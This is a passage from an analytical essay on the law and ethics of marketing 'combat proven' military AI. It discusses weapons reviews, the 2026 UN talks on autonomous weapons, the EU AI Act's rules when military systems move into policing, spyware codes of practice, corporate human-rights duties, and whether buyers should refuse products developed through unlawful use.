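| Lower score needed to classify a vehicle as military | Probably, though the programmer changes one number |
| Larger warhead | Yes, because more people nearby could be hurt |

The third row is the easiest to overlook. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's software, a higher threshold prevented most false alerts without any change to the model. An army that repeated a review only when enough code had changed would miss a change like that.

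Full reviews after every important update would be slow. A state could instead approve limits on a system's behaviour, such as a maximum rate of wrongly flagged civilian vehicles, and use automated tests to check that each new version stays within them. Reviewers would need to reassess the system only when a version failed the tests or the army wanted to use it somewhere new.

Outsiders can rarely learn whether any of this happens. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but researchers have typically identified only about 20 with a formal review process. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and very few have become public. The draft encourages states to share their practices voluntarily, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets. Until states publish more, foreign buyers have to take "passed legal review" on trust, as another claim they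 can't check.

### The UN talks after November 2026

An international treaty on autonomous weapons could make some testing duties binding. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a July 2026 draft that included testing "in realistic and variable operational environments". The draft would also have required states to ensure that a weapon identified, selected and engaged targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. These duties come closer than anything in export law to requiring the evidence that "combat proven" claims lack. However, a company might argue that battlefield testing meets them because no environment is more realistic than the front.

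The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September, after changes to the draft. The group's chair called the outcome "monumental", according to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The chair's summary still includes a requirement that people can understand the weapons' anticipated effects, but doesn't mention reliability.

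The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report, but their conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 developing an "instrument", and states will decide later whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the convention's decisions require consensus.

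*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still contained a plan to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The talks continue, but any of the states that objected in November can block a binding text in 2028.

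Even a strong treaty might not cover most AI products sold on a combat record. The December 2025 draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Lavender and Maven suggest targets to people, and pilots approve the HX-2's strikes. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would be more likely to fit the definition, which includes weapons whose operators set the type of target in advance.

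The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It warns that such weapons could spread from armies to law enforcement, where officers may use force only when absolutely necessary.

### When military AI moves to police work

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the use, so it ends when a police force starts using a military system for law enforcement. The police must then make sure the system complies with the Act. A system sold for both military and law enforcement use is covered from the start.

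The rules for facial recognition can change drastically when a system moves from military to police use. The EU AI Act bans systems that build or expand face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures online, which is essentially how Clearview AI built the product it gave to Ukraine. Even a strong record of identifying Russian soldiers would not make the practice lawful for a French police force. The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack.

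For the uses it permits, the Act sets some rules of a kind that don't exist for the claim "combat proven". Companies that sell high-risk systems, which include most systems for identifying people at a distance, must declare how accurate those systems are and which measure of accuracy they used. They must also have procedures covering where their data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. A developer that trained its software on faces from a military checkpoint would therefore have to account for the source and original purpose of that data, although the Act does not automatically forbid using it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

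The Act also generally requires companies to get informed consent from participants when they test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before selling them. Police tests can be an exception if asking for consent would defeat their purpose, but then the test must not harm the participants and the tester must delete their data. These rules would not apply to a foreign army's use of the same software in a war, so a company could get results abroad, without anyone's consent, that it could not lawfully get from a trial in Berlin.

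Essex is outside the EU, so the Act did not apply to Corsight's move into British policing.

### Spyware and the duties of companies

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024, and it produced a code of practice for governments the following year. The code encourages states to control exports of hacking tools, supervise their own agencies and use their purchasing power to favour responsible vendors. More than 20 governments endorsed it that year, including Italy and Poland, which have both had spyware scandals, but not Israel, where NSO and Paragon were founded. A government that followed the code would treat a history of abuse as a reason to reject a product, but the code is voluntary and has no penalties.

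The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, endorsed by the Human Rights Council in 2011, cover companies in every industry. Under them, a company should look for harm that it causes, contributes to or is linked to through its business relationships, and try to prevent it. If a soldier buys an ordinary camera drone in a shop and uses it in an unlawful attack, the drone's maker is probably only linked to the harm. But an arms company may be contributing to the harm if its engineers study footage of an unlawful attack, improve the targeting software and send it back for use in the next one.

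The principles aren't legally binding. A 2024 EU law turns parts of them into duties for very large companies, but it doesn't cover the distribution of weapons and other controlled products once a government has authorised their export.

In mid-2025 Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, applied such standards to dozens of companies. Her report, "From Economy of Occupation to Economy of Genocide", covers arms and technology firms including Elbit, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and NSO. She argued that the occupied territories had served as a testing ground for companies, that many had contributed to serious crimes, and that they should end the business connected to those crimes.

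Israel rejected Albanese's report as legally groundless and defamatory, and the United States imposed sanctions on her within days. Lockheed Martin replied that foreign military sales are transactions between governments. Palantir has denied any part in Lavender or the Gospel.

A special rapporteur is an independent expert, not a court, so her conclusions do not establish any company's guilt. Palantir's denial concerns two programs and does not rule out other work for Israel's military. Lockheed's reply explains who approves a sale, but under the Guiding Principles a company remains responsible for its own conduct even when a government has approved the sale.

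### Refusing products developed through unlawful use

A much stricter purchasing rule would have buyers refuse any product that a company developed through unlawful use. The usual argument for this rule is that buying such a product makes the buyer complicit. If an unlawful attack gives the seller data, a better product or an impressive video, a buyer who then buys the product lets the seller profit from the attack.

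A buyer can't have caused an attack that took place before the sale. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat contributing to someone else's wrongdoing as essential to complicity. By that standard, buying the drone is more clearly wrong if expecting such sales makes the seller or its army more likely to repeat the conduct. Someone who thinks that simply benefiting from an injustice is wrong would object even if the company had closed its weapons business and was selling its last drones.

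The law already bars some goods because of how companies produced them. The United States bans imports made with forced labour, and the EU has adopted a similar ban that applies from December 2027. The American executive order on commercial spyware is an even closer precedent, because under it a product's record of use can count against it. Before using a spyware product, an agency has to consider whether foreign governments have used it against journalists, activists or dissidents. A vendor can improve its position by cancelling an abusive customer's contract. The order delayed ICE's contract with Paragon.

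Refusing to buy also has drawbacks. An interceptor refined in a war might save people in another city, and refusing it would not help the victims of the company's other weapons. A rule that applied to products rather than whole companies would reduce this problem. One buyer acting alone may also achieve little. If a combat record brings a seller €100 million a year in extra sales, a country that accounts for 2% of those sales can remove only €2 million a year.

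Proof would be harder, because the buyer would need to know that a particular use was unlawful, that the company learned from it or used it to sell the product, and that the version on offer benefited from that use. Outsiders can't determine whether the strike in Rafael's Spike Firefly video was unlawful without knowing what intelligence the soldiers had. They also can't tell whether that strike contributed to Rafael's later improvements to the weapon.

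Buyers would almost never refuse a product if they waited for a criminal conviction, but acting on every accusation would let a competitor ruin a sale with a false one. They could instead require a company that advertises a strike to identify it and supply the results of an independent investigation, and disregard the strike as evidence if the company doesn't. This would not keep out a product with an unlawful history, but it would prevent the seller from gaining from an attack that it refused to explain.

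Testing in self-defence and testing on an occupied population also affect different people. Russian soldiers in Ukraine do not consent to battlefield testing, but the law of war permits attacks on them. Ukrainian civilians near the front have no say in the testing either, though the army conducting it is trying to protect them from an invasion. Palestinians in the West Bank cannot vote for the government whose army scans their faces, and they may live under its cameras for decades. The International Court of Justice advised in 2024 that Israel's continued presence in the occupied territories was unlawful and that other states must not help to maintain it. Whether buying surveillance equipment counts as help is open to dispute.

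The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects people under occupation, forbids "medical or scientific experiments" on them that are not needed for their medical treatment. Its drafters were thinking of doctors who had experimented on prisoners, so applying the ban to facial recognition at a checkpoint would stretch its meaning considerably. Other rules, such as the duty to treat people humanely, are a firmer basis for objecting to it.

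Self-defence does not make every test acceptable, so it makes more sense to judge each operation than to approve everything from Ukraine and reject everything from Israel. Ukraine has a right to resist Russia, but that doesn't excuse a strike on a civilian bus. Israel also says that it is defending itself, and an Israeli interceptor that destroys a missile aimed at a town isn't a test on Palestinians.

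It also matters whether the army would have acted the same way without a product to improve or sell. If it watched a neighbourhood longer than necessary or chose a riskier weapon in order to collect data, people suffered for the sake of the product. The company representative who told Stockmarr that military use "automatically" tests equipment described a more ordinary arrangement, in which the company learns from operations the army would have carried out anyway. There the testing adds less to the wrong, but if the operation was unlawful, the company still profited from it.
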